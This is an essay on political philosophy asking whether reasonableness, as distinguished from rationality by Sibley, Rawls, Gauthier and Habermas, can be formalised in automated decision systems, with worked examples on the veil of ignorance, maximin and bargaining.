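# Can reasonableness be formalised in automated decision systems?

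## What separates the reasonable from the rational

Political philosophers distinguish being rational from being reasonable. A rational person chooses effective means to their own ends and orders those ends consistently, whatever they are. A reasonable person is willing to propose and keep terms that others could also accept, and gives weight to other people's claims for their own sake. Economists and computer scientists have long defined rationality mathematically, as choosing the best option under some ranking of outcomes. It is much less clear that anyone can do the same for reasonableness. This has some practical importance because automated decision systems (software that makes, or largely determines, decisions about people or actions that affect them) now drive cars and assess welfare claims, and people expect reasonable conduct in both.

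W. M. Sibley, a philosopher at the University of Manitoba, drew the distinction in a short 1953 paper, which Xavier (2025) translated into Portuguese in *O racional versus o razoável*. He imagined two people, A and B, with equally strong claims to a sum of money, perhaps the commission on a sale they both helped make. A can keep all of it, and does so, giving B's claim no weight. Sibley expected most of us to call this selfish and morally wrong, and also unreasonable, particularly if B had protested. A would treat the harm to B as a reason to act differently only if it might rebound on A himself.

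Whether A is also irrational depends on facts about A. If "irrational" means foolish or unintelligent, an egoist who wants as much as possible for himself is irrational only when he miscalculates, for instance by losing a partner worth more to him than the money. Sibley allowed that the old argument that injustice always harms the unjust person in the end, which goes back to Plato's *Republic*, might be sound. But showing that an unreasonable person is also foolish requires that argument and a theory of what human beings really need, so "unreasonable" and "irrational" cannot be synonyms, at least here.

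For Sibley, a rational person understands the ends they are pursuing, including how those ends will affect others. When two ends conflict, they choose the one they would prefer after informed reflection. They then choose the means supported by the best evidence, and act on their decision even if their mood changes. A can meet all these conditions. He can even study B's interests carefully, because a prudent egoist needs to know how other people will react. But he does not weigh B's interests equally with his own, which a disinterested spectator would do. Sibley argued that this requires not only a good intellect but also a sympathetic disposition and a readiness to justify one's conduct by a principle to which everyone concerned can appeal.

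Sibley therefore denied that reasonableness follows from intelligence. Like Hume, he held that reasoning can start only once someone has an end. An egoist who fears penalties can conclude that they should behave reasonably, but only as long as the penalties remain. Sibley thought Kant had captured the essence of reasonableness in his demand that principles hold universally, but had been wrong to try to derive it from rationality alone. Sibley still thought morality involved more than feeling, because someone who already wants to act reasonably can work out by reflection which principles that commits them to, and must then give other people reasons rather than emotions.

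If Sibley is right, an automated system can calculate what a commitment to being reasonable requires, much as it can calculate what greed requires. But calculation cannot produce the commitment itself, so someone has to build it into the system.

### Rawls: fair terms among equals

In *Justice as Fairness* (2001), John Rawls credited Sibley with the distinction but narrowed it by tying reasonableness to cooperation among equals. Reasonable people are ready to propose fair terms of cooperation, or to accept them from others, and they keep to those terms even when this disadvantages them, provided that others do too. Fair terms are ones that each participant may reasonably accept if everyone else accepts them, and everyone who does their part benefits by a public and agreed standard. Rawls contrasted such cooperation with mere coordination, such as activity that an absolute central authority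 directs. People in a stronger bargaining position can be perfectly rational in refusing fair terms.

This account rests on two capacities that Rawls called the moral powers. A capacity for a sense of justice is the ability to understand the principles that set fair terms, to apply them, and to act *from* them and not merely in accordance with them. A capacity for a conception of the good is the ability to form, revise and rationally pursue a view of what makes a life worthwhile. Siani (2019), in *Construing the Reasonable*, pairs the sense of justice with the reasonable and the conception of the good with the rational. The requirement to act *from* principles limits what automation could achieve even in the best case. Software may produce the decisions that fair terms require, but a formal procedure can do this without settling whether anything in the software is moved by those terms.

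A merely rational agent can still feel affection for others. Siani quotes a footnote from Rawls's *Political Liberalism* (1993) about rational agents with special loyalties, who would recognise other people's claims only because of those bonds. So if A shares the commission because B is his brother, he has not yet shown that he is reasonable. He may still lack the desire to cooperate fairly as such, with people whose claims count whether or not he is fond of them.

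Sibley also considered a variation in which A is prosperous and B is desperate, but A still takes the money. Sibley argued that this does not make A irrational, because "greater value" always means greater from somebody's point of view, and from A's point of view the money has gone to the right place. An informed, impartial and sympathetic observer would judge that B should have it, and could call A unreasonable, but could not call A irrational without knowing what A wants. Being rational therefore does not commit anyone to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most welfare overall. A reasonable person will consider the sum of gains and losses, though Sibley suspected that the sum might not be enough.

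Rawls further separated reasonableness from maximising total welfare by placing reciprocity between altruistic impartiality and mutual advantage. Suppose A holds a £1,000 commission that could be shared with B, and every pound would do B three times as much good as it would do A. A self-interested A keeps the £1,000. A maximiser of total welfare gives all of it to B, and would give all of it to A if the figures were reversed, regardless of who had done the work. Under reciprocity, A and B look for a division that each could accept as a person with an equal claim, perhaps £500 each, or perhaps more for B because of need.

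Rawls attributed disagreement between reasonable people to what he called the burdens of judgement. The evidence may be complex and conflicting. People who agree on which considerations matter may weigh them differently. Concepts are vague and need interpretation in hard cases. People assess evidence and values in light of their whole life's experience, which differs from person to person. There are often different kinds of considerations on both sides, which makes an overall assessment difficult. People can therefore disagree without being selfish or making a mistake in logic. A and B might both be entirely reasonable and still differ over whether finding the customer counts for more than closing the sale. Rawls concluded that even fully reasonable people are unlikely to agree on many important political questions after free and open discussion. He denied that this amounts to scepticism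 about values.

For cases where people cannot be expected to agree on the answer, *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited* (Rawls, 1997) offers a weaker standard, the criterion of reciprocity. Whoever proposes terms must believe that other citizens could reasonably accept them as free and equal people, and not because they were dominated, manipulated or pressured by a weaker position. This criterion is part of what Rawls called public reason, which requires those who exercise political power to justify it with reasons that citizens of differing beliefs could accept. A person may understand an explanation without being able to accept it as a justification. Rawls's example was Servetus, who could understand why Calvin wanted to burn him at the stake, but this did not mean that Calvin had given him a reason he could accept. Rawls also expected citizens to be open to revising their political opinions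 through discussion, and the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas went further by demanding actual public argument.

### Doubts about the contrast

Ordinary language only modestly supports the distinction. Kleszcz (2021) reports that dictionaries sometimes treat the two words as interchangeable, and that the *Oxford English Dictionary* often does. Sibley himself pointed out that a "reasonable" risk in an investment is just a rational one. The case for the distinction should therefore depend mainly on whether there are two different concepts, rather than on how people use the words.

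The legal philosophers Gardner and Macklem (2002), in *Reasons, Reasoning, Reasonableness*, hold that being reasonable is exactly the same as being rational. Both mean having the capacity and the tendency to act, think and feel always for undefeated reasons, which are reasons that no other consideration outweighs or rules out. They think that philosophers who contrast the two, including Rawls and T. M. Scanlon, too often seem to rely on a parody of rationality, such as the pure instrumentalist who never questions his goals.

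Gardner and Macklem's position has some force because they take reasons to be facts, not beliefs. If there is a bomb in a woman's post, she has a reason not to open it, whether or not she knows. It seems to follow that if B's claim is a reason for A to share the commission, it remains a reason even if A is indifferent to it, and A may fail to be rational in their sense however cleverly he calculates. They also hold that rationality itself leaves room for choice, whereas others use reasonableness to provide that room. In one of their examples, a woman must choose between seeing *Casablanca* with her father and playing tennis with her brother, and neither option has weightier reasons behind it. If the reasons were exactly equal, the news that the cinema has a fresh print would settle the matter. It may not, and then the options are incommensurable, meaning that neither is better and yet they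 are not equal, and she may rationally choose either.

Much of this dispute is about how broadly to define "rational", and that part can be resolved. Gardner and Macklem use the word broadly, so that a rational person already responds to whatever claims other people really have. Even in this broad sense, the reasons A gets from his own goals can be separated from the reasons B's claim gives him. Formal methods require that separation because the familiar mathematics of choice takes a person's goals as given. Calling this narrower kind of rationality a parody does not provide a formula for the rest. The *Casablanca* example is harder to dismiss. A procedure that gives each option a single numerical score can only show one as better or the two as tied, and any small addition to one option breaks a tie. It has no natural way to represent the woman's situation.

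Other critics accept that there could be two ideas but doubt that Rawls kept them apart. According to *The reasonable and the rational* (2015), an entry in *The Cambridge Rawls Lexicon*, *A Theory of Justice* described the theory of justice as part of the theory of rational choice, a claim that drew severe criticism and that Rawls eventually abandoned. The entry adds that it is not always clear which of the two he meant to be broader. Puri (2015), in *Finding Reasons for being Reasonable*, argues that Rawls's own arguments make the reasonable look like a derivative of the rational, yet Rawls uses the word "reasonable" as if he had established its independence. Young (2005), in *The (Un)Reasonableness of Rawlsian Rationality*, calls the distinction "more chimerical than real" and would rather have public regulation protect the principles of reasonableness than rely on individuals to be reasonable.

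Rawls had a fair reply to the charge that he derived fairness from rational self-interest. In *Justice as Fairness*, he called his earlier remark that the theory of justice is part of the theory of rational choice simply a mistake, and explained the structure he had intended. The parties in the original position, his thought experiment for choosing principles of justice, choose rationally, but under limits on what they know and how they stand to one another. Those limits express what is reasonable, so the reasonable has priority and constrains the rational. Fairness is built into the conditions of the choice rather than derived from a calculation of advantage.

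That reply exposes Rawls to a more serious complaint, that he has not justified the fairness he built in beforehand. He declined to define either term explicitly and left readers to gather the meaning from use. Siani calls the notion under-determined, and notes that Habermas and the American pragmatist Richard Rorty, who draw opposite conclusions, find much the same ambiguity in it, since the reasonable might be a capacity of human beings in general or a cultural trait of liberal democracies. Bird-Pollan (2009), in *Rawls*, objects that Rawls gave up Kant's attempt to prove that we are committed to respecting one another, and so never shows that we share his starting point. Forst (2017), in *Political Liberalism*, disputes the familiar interpretation of Rawls's later work and holds that its Kantian content lies mostly in the word "reasonable".

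Rawls can answer part of this objection. His theory does not fail if it leaves the egoist unpersuaded, because he did not set out to convert him. Sibley also accepted that argument alone will not make an egoist reasonable. Rawls began with ideas he found in the public culture of democratic societies, above all the idea of society as a fair system of cooperation, and asked whether principles built on them would fit people's considered judgements after reflection. This leaves open how far those ideas can justify anything to people who do not already accept them, and what they imply in a given case. A philosopher can leave "reasonable" undefined and let readers learn its meaning from examples, but a programmer has to define it or at least choose the examples.

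### From an idea to a procedure

Rawls's *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) asks whether there is a reasonable method for deciding between competing interests. It first defines competent judges as people of ordinary intelligence and knowledge who look for reasons on both sides, reconsider their views in light of discussion, try to allow for their own biases, and can imagine other people's interests as if they were their own. The next step is to gather their considered judgements on real conflicts, made without fear or personal gain and after everyone concerned has had a chance to speak. The last step is to look for principles that would lead to the same verdicts, case by case, if a competent person applied them consistently. Rawls does not define competent judges by the principles they accept, because that would make the argument circular.

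Rawls's 1951 method treats disagreement differently from his later work. If a third of the judges decided one way, a third the other way, and the rest could not say, Rawls excluded their verdicts, because he saw no ground for confidence in a judgement that competent people dispute. Fifty years later, he regarded such splits as a normal feature of a free society, explained by the burdens of judgement. Anyone who trains software on people's verdicts has to choose, knowingly or not, between excluding disputed verdicts and accepting the disagreement as normal.

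The 1951 method still needed a person to apply the principles intelligently. For automation, a formal decision procedure is a stated method that takes specified inputs and reaches a verdict by fixed or learned steps, without fresh judgement at the point of use. Lawyers similarly distinguish rules from standards. A rule, such as a limit of 45 miles an hour, fixes in advance what complies, while a standard, such as "drive at a reasonable speed", leaves that to judgement in each case. Rules are easier to automate and make it clearer to people what is allowed, but a driver doing 44 in thick fog obeys the limit and still drives unreasonably. Formalising a standard usually means replacing it with something that works like a rule, although a trained model may encode that rule in a form nobody can read.

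There are broadly three ways to formalise reasonableness, which the quarrel over the commission can illustrate. *Specifying* means writing down the criteria, as in a formula that divides the £1,000 in proportion to the hours that A and B each worked. *Predicting* means reproducing people's verdicts, as when a model trained on thousands of past disputes estimates which split most people would call reasonable. *Modelling agreement* means representing how people come to agree, as when a program passes offers and objections between stand-ins for A and B until neither has an objection left. In all three, the commitment that Sibley described comes from people, not the calculation. Whoever chose hours as the measure put it into the formula. The trained model gets it from the people who judged the old disputes and from whoever selected them, and the stand-ins can object only on grounds that a designer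 has allowed.

Borrowing from Rawls also requires some caution, because he meant his principles for the basic structure of society, its main political and social institutions, and warned against assuming that they would suit associations and social practices generally. The gap between two cars is far from that subject, though a state's decision to stop someone's benefit is much closer to the kind of power he had in mind. The general idea of terms that others could accept still applies to both cases, and we can ask four questions about any attempt to turn it into a procedure.

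1. Where does the normative judgement enter the procedure? It may sit in a threshold, a weight, the choice of training data, or a decision about what counts as harm.
2. Who sets it? An engineer, a legislature and a panel of survey respondents have very different claims to do so.
3. What happens to reasonable disagreement? A designer can average it away, throw out the split cases as Rawls did in 1951, or keep it visible in the result.
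4. Can the people affected challenge the result? Contestation means the power to challenge a decision, or the standard behind it, and to get an answer. In Sibley's example B can at least take the matter up with A.

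## Rawls's original position: fair terms found by rational choice

The original position is a thought experiment in which imaginary people choose principles of justice for a society without knowing who they will be in it. Rawls used it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to argue for his own principles. It is the most famous attempt to reach reasonable terms through rational choice, and it is an example of specifying, because Rawls wrote down the conditions of the choice. We can enter the original position without forgetting anything, by leaving personal facts out of our reasoning, as a mathematician does when checking a proof.

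### The procedure

In Rawls's original position, the choice is made by "the parties", each of whom acts as a trustee for one citizen and tries to do as well as possible for that citizen. The parties are simply rational, and would rather satisfy more of their aims than fewer. They neither envy one another nor try to help one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* gives a reason for leaving benevolence out. If the parties also cared about the citizens the others represent, Rawls would have had to say how much, perhaps half as much as about their own or a fifth as much, and there is no clear answer.

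The choice is fair because the parties make it behind a "veil of ignorance". They do not know whether their client is rich or poor, male or female, talented or not, what the client believes and values, or their society's history and wealth. They do know general facts about economics, psychology and the other sciences, that resources are moderately scarce, and that reasonable people disagree about religion and morality. Rawls thought John Locke's social contract showed what happens without a veil. Locke's parties know their own sex and property, so most of them could rationally accept a constitution that reserves political rights for a small class of propertied men, because they would still gain something from living under a government.

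The parties act as trustees who do not know what their clients want, so Rawls has them seek primary goods, which are useful for almost any plan of life. These goods are rights and liberties, powers and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social conditions that support self-respect. The parties prefer more of them to less, and also want their clients to be able to develop the two moral powers.

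The parties choose from a list of principles rather than inventing their own or bargaining over them. Rawls took the list from the history of political philosophy. It includes several kinds of utilitarianism, rational egoism, perfectionism (the view that society should promote human excellence), intuitionism (the view that we must weigh several principles case by case), and Rawls's own principles. The parties compare the options in pairs until they agree unanimously on one. Principles score better if they are general, apply to everyone, rank conflicting claims, are publicly known, and have the final word. Generality rules out proper names, so nobody can propose that society should serve Smith's interests. Publicity counts against any principle that works only while most people are unaware of it. The utilitarian Henry Sidgwick was prepared to accept such a morality, known only to "an enlightened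 few".

The decision is permanent, and the parties must expect to be able to keep to it willingly, wherever their clients end up. Rawls called this the strains of commitment. He argued that the parties would choose two principles. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties. The second requires fair equality of opportunity and allows inequalities of income and wealth only if they benefit the least advantaged as much as possible. Rawls called this limit on inequalities the difference principle. Liberty takes priority over opportunity, and opportunity over the difference principle.

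The parties' motives are not reasonable, because they give no weight to one another's claims. But each party might represent anyone, so purely rational reasoning leads them to consider how a principle would affect the interests of people in every position. Rawls described this as "the Reasonable frames the Rational". Someone makes the normative judgement before the parties choose, by deciding which facts to hide from them, which goods to count and which principles to list, as Rawls did in *A Theory of Justice*.

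The veil also removes disagreement from the procedure. The parties have the same information and aims, so an argument that convinces one will convince them all. They know that real citizens disagree, but only as a general fact, and this gives them a reason to protect freedom of conscience.

People still have to exercise judgement after the parties have chosen their principles. Rawls's priority rules rank liberty above economic gains, but no rule ranks the basic liberties against one another, for example when a law against hate speech sets free expression against personal security. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts that reasonable people will often disagree about these conflicts and legislatures or courts will have to settle them. The original position is therefore at most a procedure for choosing principles, and automating decisions under those principles would require, among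 other things, a way to settle such conflicts.

### A choice between two societies

To see how determinate the choice is, suppose the parties must choose between two societies, X and Y, each with three positions that a client is equally likely to occupy. The incomes are 10, 60 and 80 in X, and 30, 40 and 50 in Y. Here are four ways to compare them.

| Rule | Society X | Society Y | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
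| Average income | 50 | 40 | X |
| Average square root of income | 6.62 | 6.29 | X |
| Average natural logarithm of income | 3.59 | 3.67 | Y |
| Lowest income | 10 | 30 | Y |

The square root and the logarithm of income are two possible measures of utility, the good an income does the person who has it. On both measures, extra money matters less to someone who already has plenty, but the effect is stronger with the logarithm. A rise from 10 to 30 does as much good as a rise from 30 to 90 on the logarithmic measure, but only as much as a rise from 30 to about 61 on the square-root measure. The last rule, maximin, picks the option whose worst outcome is best and ignores everything else.

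The economist John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to argue for utilitarianism. Someone who chooses impartially does not know which position they will have. If they have no reason to think one position more likely than another, they should treat all of them as equally likely, a rule known as the principle of insufficient reason. A rational person then maximises expected utility, which is each outcome's utility multiplied by its probability and added up. With three equally likely positions, that is

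(utility in position 1 + utility in position 2 + utility in position 3) ÷ 3,

which is just the average utility of the society. So Harsanyi concluded that rational people behind a veil would choose the principle of average utility and not Rawls's principles.

We cannot use Harsanyi's argument to choose between X and Y until we know the utility curve. X is better under a square-root curve and Y under a logarithmic one, while a fifth-root curve makes the two societies almost exactly level. Harsanyi's chooser is supposed to get this information from people themselves, since the chooser knows everyone's desires and circumstances and is ignorant only of which person they will be. Rawls objected to this thinner veil because it takes existing desires as given, including desires that an unjust society has produced. Counting everyone's preferences equally does not make a law that satisfies racist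 preferences just.

Rawls thought the parties should use maximin, choosing as if an enemy were going to assign their place in society. He thought this rule was rational under three conditions, though not a good rule in general: the chooser has little or no basis for estimating probabilities; the option that maximin picks guarantees an acceptable result, so that gains above that level matter relatively little; and the other options have possible outcomes that the chooser could not accept.

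The example meets these conditions only if we add some facts. Suppose a decent life requires 25. Then everyone in Y has enough, a third of the people in X do not, and the case for Y is strong. If a decent life requires only 8, everyone in X has enough too, and maximin looks much too cautious. The table also assumes that we know the probabilities, but Rawls denied that the parties would know them. He later gave the condition about unknown probabilities only a minor role and rested the argument on the other two, which both depend on a judgement about what people can accept.

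A change of numbers makes it easier to see why Harsanyi called maximin irrational. Suppose the incomes in X are 29, 600 and 800. Maximin still favours Y, because its lowest income is 30, although the other two positions in X are much better. Rawls himself discussed a similar case, a choice between a gamble that yields 0 or *n* and one that yields 1/*n* or 1. For almost any *n*, it would be foolish to take the second gamble just because its worst result is slightly above zero. His defenders reply that it can still be sensible if you need 1/*n* to save your life.

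Rawls also denied that he had made the parties timid. They do not know their own attitudes to risk, and a person can buy fire insurance without being unusually afraid of fires. The choice of principles is unlike ordinary gambles because it cannot be repeated. Even someone who loves risk has reason to be careful, because a bad choice could leave them in a repressive society that bans gambling.

Harsanyi could accept much of this and reflect it in the utility figures. If an income of 10 is a disaster, its utility should be extremely low, and expected utility will then favour Y without maximin. I think this is a good reply if the argument is only about money, but Rawls relied on maximin mainly to defend the basic liberties and equal opportunity. He argued that people who would gamble away their freedom of conscience for a chance of greater benefits do not understand what it is to have conscientious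 beliefs. His first principle protects that freedom even where the principle of utility would restrict it. He gave separate arguments for the difference principle. He agreed that maximin is not the right rule for comparing it with a mixed view that guarantees liberties, opportunities and a social minimum and then maximises average utility.

Some positions fall between Harsanyi's and Rawls's. In a 2017 article that Véronique Munoz-Dardé discusses in Revista IDEES, the philosopher Lara Buchak treats the original position as a choice by risk-weighted expected utility. The chooser starts with the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, but may give an improvement less weight than its probability. If we use plain incomes and square the probabilities, society X scores 10 + (2/3)² × 50 + (1/3)² × 20, or about 34.4, and Y scores about 35.6. Y scores slightly higher even though the calculation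 counts every position and income has no diminishing value. A designer who wanted to program the rational choice behind the veil would therefore have to decide how to treat risk, which Rawls and Harsanyi disagreed about, before the program could produce an answer.

### From a decision procedure to a political conception

Rawls had hoped to find a method for ethics well before he published the original position. *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics* (1951) argues that the objectivity of ethics depends on whether there is a reasonable method for testing moral rules and decisions, not on whether special moral objects exist. His model was inductive logic, the study of how evidence supports a theory. Scientists can agree on standards of evidence without a recipe for discovering theories. Rawls likewise denied that there was any mechanical way to discover moral principles, but he offered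 a way to justify them once someone had thought of them.

Rawls set four tests for a principle. First, it should match the considered judgements of competent people. Second, it should be able to win their acceptance after free criticism and open discussion. Third, it should help to resolve questions that still trouble them, such as the justification of punishment. Fourth, it should sometimes prevail over a judgement that conflicts with it. Rawls gave the example of people who blame others for traits they could not have changed. They often withdraw the blame, rather than give up the rule against condemning people for what they could not help, when someone points out the conflict.

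The preface to *A Theory of Justice* describes the book as following the 1951 paper "with some modifications", but Rawls now described the project more ambitiously. In his review, *Justice, Fairness and Rationality*, the philosopher Joel Feinberg called the book "unremittingly rationalistic in spirit". He quoted Rawls's claim that moral philosophy is part of the theory of rational choice, and his remark that we should aim for "a kind of moral geometry". A reader could easily conclude that Rawls meant to prove his principles to any rational person, much as Euclid proved theorems from axioms.

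Rawls withdrew the claim in a footnote to his 1985 essay *Justice as Fairness: Political not Metaphysical*, years before the better-known correction in *Justice as Fairness*. The parties still choose rationally, so the procedure hardly changes. But their choice can no longer give a purely rational person a reason to accept the conditions under which they choose.

Munoz-Dardé thinks the first version of *A Theory of Justice* equivocated between two projects. One would prove to self-interested people that certain principles serve their interests. The other would take people who already want institutions to be just and help them organise the reasons they share, such as the belief that racial discrimination is wrong. She thinks the original position serves the second project, so she believes the complaint that the parties might choose something else misses the point. On her reading, Rawls designed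 the procedure to illustrate principles he had already stated and to show how they fit together.

This reading fits what Rawls wrote later, but the objections still matter. If Harsanyi is right about what rational parties would choose, the conditions Rawls thought fair do not support his principles. Rawls then has to change either the conditions or the principles, and readers need some way to decide which.

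### Reflective equilibrium

Rawls's answer was reflective equilibrium. We begin with judgements we are confident about, for instance that slavery is unjust, and describe a choice situation that seems fair. Then we work out which principles it leads to. If they conflict with our judgements, we can revise the judgements, the principles, or the description of the situation, and we keep adjusting until all three fit together. Under the fourth test of 1951, a principle could already overturn a judgement, but in *A Theory of Justice* we can also revise the choice situation.

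Rawls changed the design in response to criticism. In his preface, he credited Allan Gibbard's objections to an early version of the veil with leading him to the idea of primary goods. The philosopher David Diamond complained that he had ignored the importance of status, and Rawls eventually added self-respect to the list. The first edition also suggested that the parties might be "heads of families", so that they would care about their descendants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Further Topics on the Original Position* recounts Susan Okin's objection that heads of families would be men and that wives would go unrepresented. The revised edition drops this assumption and protects later generations by having the parties assume that earlier generations followed the same principles they are choosing.

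Charles Mills argued that principles chosen for an ideally just society are no use for judging a racist one, and that a theory for actual societies must include knowledge of their racial history, which the veil of ignorance hides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defends Rawls by arguing that we need a standard of justice before we can tell how far a society falls short of it, and that we can bring the history back when we decide how to repair the damage. We do seem to need a standard, but this doesn't show that people who know nothing of the history would choose the right one.

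A theorist using reflective equilibrium can adjust the conditions of the original position until it produces the result they wanted. Rawls was open about adjusting them, but he required independent support for each condition. For example, we can defend hiding the parties' race from them on the grounds that race is no reason to give someone fewer rights. This requirement limits how far anyone can rig the procedure, but two careful people could still reach different equilibria because they began with different convictions or gave up different ones when their convictions conflicted. The original position has no step for deciding between these equilibria, so they would have to argue about it. The 1951 tests already relied on open discussion among competent judges.

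### Gauthier: a bargain without a veil

The philosopher David Gauthier took up the project that Rawls had abandoned. In *Morality, Rational Choice, and Semantic Representation*, he welcomed the 1985 footnote as a sign that Rawls now understood his own theory better, and claimed that developing moral theory as rational choice theory was a new venture. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), he argues that people who care only about their own aims would still accept moral limits on how they pursue them. Gauthier's bargainers know who they are and what they have, so no veil of ignorance makes them impartial.

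They bargain because they can produce more together than separately. Each has a fallback, which is what they would get without an agreement, and each begins by claiming as much as they could get without making the others worse off than their fallbacks. These claims add up to more than there is, so people have to make concessions. Gauthier measured a person's relative concession as

(claim − final share) ÷ (claim − fallback).

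Someone who gets their full claim concedes 0, and someone who gets only their fallback concedes 1. Gauthier argued that nobody can rationally expect another person to make a larger relative concession than they would be willing to themselves. Rational bargainers would therefore settle on the outcome that makes the largest relative concession as small as possible. He called this the principle of minimax relative concession.

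Suppose that Sibley's A and B can earn a £1,000 commission by working together but nothing alone. Each claims the full £1,000. Even if neither cares about fairness, they settle on £500 each, so each concedes half of what they could have gained.

Gauthier also had to explain why either of them would keep the agreement once cheating became profitable. He argued that people disposed to cooperate with other cooperators will get more opportunities to do so, as long as others can tell reasonably well who has that disposition. A rational person would therefore choose to have it, even though it sometimes means passing up a gain. This is an ingenious answer to Sibley's egoist, who behaved well only while he feared a penalty.

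But the bargain depends on where people start. Suppose A has better contacts and could have earned £600 without B. A can still claim £1,000, but B can now claim only £400, since A would refuse any deal worth less than £600. Equal relative concessions give A £800 and B £200. If A can keep the whole £1,000, as in Sibley's original story, there is nothing to bargain about and B gets nothing. The formula is impartial between A and B, but its result still reflects their unequal starting power.

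Gauthier saw part of this problem and limited what can count as a fallback. Under his version of the Lockean proviso, a person's fallback may not include anything gained by making others worse off than they would have been in that person's absence. This rules out the £600 if A got it by seizing B's share, but not if A could earn it because of a better education or richer friends. Rawls's veil hides advantages of this kind because he thought people should not be able to use their favourable position to extract better terms from others.

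Gauthier argued that the proviso is itself rational, because people have no reason to comply willingly with a bargain that rests on coercion. But someone with no better option may have good reason to comply, particularly if the stronger side can punish them. If A is strong enough, he can rationally ignore the proviso. So the proviso seems to me to serve the same purpose as Rawls's veil and to need the same kind of moral defence. Gauthier's theory works best when people are roughly equal and need each other, but fair terms matter most to people who are weaker and whom others don't need.

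### An AI agent behind the veil

Rawls excluded bargaining, which led to a different objection. If the parties all have the same information and motives, one of them could make the choice alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this objection to Jean Hampton and Gauthier, and Habermas similarly charged that a single person could run Rawls's procedure. The encyclopedia answers that people can agree without bargaining. The parties exchange commitments, as people do when they marry or found a political community, and each must consider whether everyone could keep them. This explains why Rawls wrote of a contract, but a careful person could still work out alone which commitments everyone could keep.

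If one reasoner is enough for the Rawlsian deliberation, perhaps that reasoner could be a machine. Ashrafian proposed that an AI agent should carry out the deliberation and produce an "algorithmic social contract" for a human society. *Participation, prediction, and publicity* (Bay, 2023) describes and criticises this proposal. Ashrafian argued that irrationality and bias have spoiled human contracts, while designers can build an algorithm with no personal interests to set aside. He thought that current technology was good enough, and he would let the population choose and change the algorithm.

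Ashrafian at least applied Rawls's theory to the subject Rawls intended, the basic arrangement of a whole society. Rawls called the difference principle a macro principle, not a micro one, and an example shows why software should not apply maximin to each decision separately. An agency might make two rounds of awards to A and B. In the first, it can give them 2 each, or 1 to A and 6 to B. In the second, it can give them 2 each, or 6 to A and 1 to B. Maximin picks the equal split both times, so each person ends up with 4. Choosing the unequal split both times would have given each of them 7.

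Bay argues that the proposal contradicts Rawls's theory even at the right scale. For Rawls, fair terms of cooperation come from an agreement among the people who cooperate. Citizens have a duty to support and improve just institutions, using their own sense of justice. A third party cannot dictate the contract to them, even one they built. Bay adds that the original position represents free and equal persons, and he argues that an AI agent is neither. It is not free because it carries out a function that turns inputs into actions and has no goals of its own. It can never be equal to a human because its body, history and kind of intelligence are different. He therefore also rejects a mixed procedure in which people and AI agents deliberate together.

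The point about freedom and equality is less convincing than the point about authority. Rawls's parties are artificial characters too, and the people who must be free and equal are the citizens they represent. A program that worked out which society maximin favours would be doing what we did with the incomes of X and Y, which is consistent with Rawls's approach. The conflict arises when the program's answer becomes binding. Rawls offered his argument to readers who could reject a condition, as Okin did, or decide that the result was unacceptable and go back to look for the mistake. People governed by Ashrafian's contract would need to keep that power.

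Ashrafian's proposal lets people change the algorithm, but Bay shows that this creates a dilemma. If people can change it however they like, the social contract may stop being Rawlsian. To prevent this, they would have to deliberate about the changes under the conditions of the original position. But if they can do that, they can deliberate about the contract itself and do not need the AI agent.

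## Habermas's objection: reasonable terms need actual public argument

Jürgen Habermas thought citizens should deliberate about terms themselves, rather than Rawls's imaginary parties in the original position. If he was right, no procedure can produce reasonable terms by itself, whether a philosopher or a computer carries it out, because terms become reasonable partly through people's arguments about them.

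### The discourse principle and the principle of universalisation

People usually get along because they share many assumptions. When one of these breaks down, they can stop and give one another reasons, aiming to convince everybody. Habermas called this "discourse". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists some rules for it, which he borrowed from the legal philosopher Robert Alexy. Anyone who can speak and act may take part. They may make or question any claim and express their attitudes, desires and needs, and nobody may coerce them into keeping quiet. Participants must also be sincere, and must justify what they say on request or explain why they will not.

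Habermas's discourse principle (D) uses this conversation to test norms, or rules about how people should act. In his 1992 version, a norm is valid only if everyone it might affect could agree to it as a participant in rational discourse. *Habermas and Rawls on an Epistemic Status of the Principles of Justice* (Kędziora, 2019) quotes a translation that has "just those" norms instead of "only those". Anyone formalising the principle would have to choose between the two wordings, because possible agreement is necessary for validity under both but sufficient only under "just those".

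The principle of universalisation (U) applies specifically to moral norms. Participants work out what would probably happen if everyone followed the norm, including the side effects, and how this would affect each person's interests and values. The norm is valid if and only if everyone concerned could freely and jointly accept these results. Suppose A proposes that whoever signs a contract should keep the whole commission. If every firm followed this norm, people who find customers but don't sign contracts would work for nothing. They could hardly accept that, so the norm fails even though it suits A.

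The parties also have to agree because they are convinced by reasons. In *A Genealogical Analysis of the Cognitive Content of Morality*, Habermas distinguishes this from entering a contract because it serves one's own interests. Gauthier's bargainers split the commission because neither can get more, so they have only entered a contract.

Habermas intended people to apply (U) together, although it looks like something a computer could check, with a norm as its input and a yes or no as its output. Kant had asked each person whether they could will their principle as a universal law, but Habermas, following Thomas McCarthy, wanted each person to submit the principle to everyone else and find out whether they could all agree. According to Habermas (1998), Kant assumed that we can imagine ourselves into anyone's situation, but this works only when people have fairly similar lives and interests.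 Where they don't, each person has to test the norm from their own understanding of themselves and the world.

Habermas tried to derive (U) logically from the rules of discourse and a minimal idea of what it means to justify a norm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, almost none of his followers or critics think the derivation succeeds, and he later presented (U) as a hypothesis supported by inference to the best explanation. The philosopher Seyla Benhabib argued that (U) was redundant and that (D) should rest openly on moral premises about universal respect and equal reciprocity.

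Benhabib seems right that the theory needs moral premises. Two people could follow all of Alexy's rules because they enjoy winning arguments, without caring about each other's interests. Habermas therefore faces much the same difficulty as Rawls. Rawls built fairness into the conditions under which the parties choose, and Habermas built it into the rules about who may speak and whose acceptance counts.

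### The exchange of 1995

Habermas criticised Rawls in *Reconciliation through the Public Use of Reason*, published in *The Journal of Philosophy* in 1995, and Rawls replied in the same issue. Habermas called their disagreement a family dispute because he thought both were reworking Kant.

The parties reason from self-interest, but they represent citizens who have a sense of justice, respect other people's interests on principle, and can change their minds in public debate. Habermas doubted that parties without these traits could understand what the traits are worth to those citizens. Rawls could give the parties more moral understanding, and he had already let them know that they would keep to whatever they agreed. But as the parties become more like moral people, the theory relies less on rational choice.

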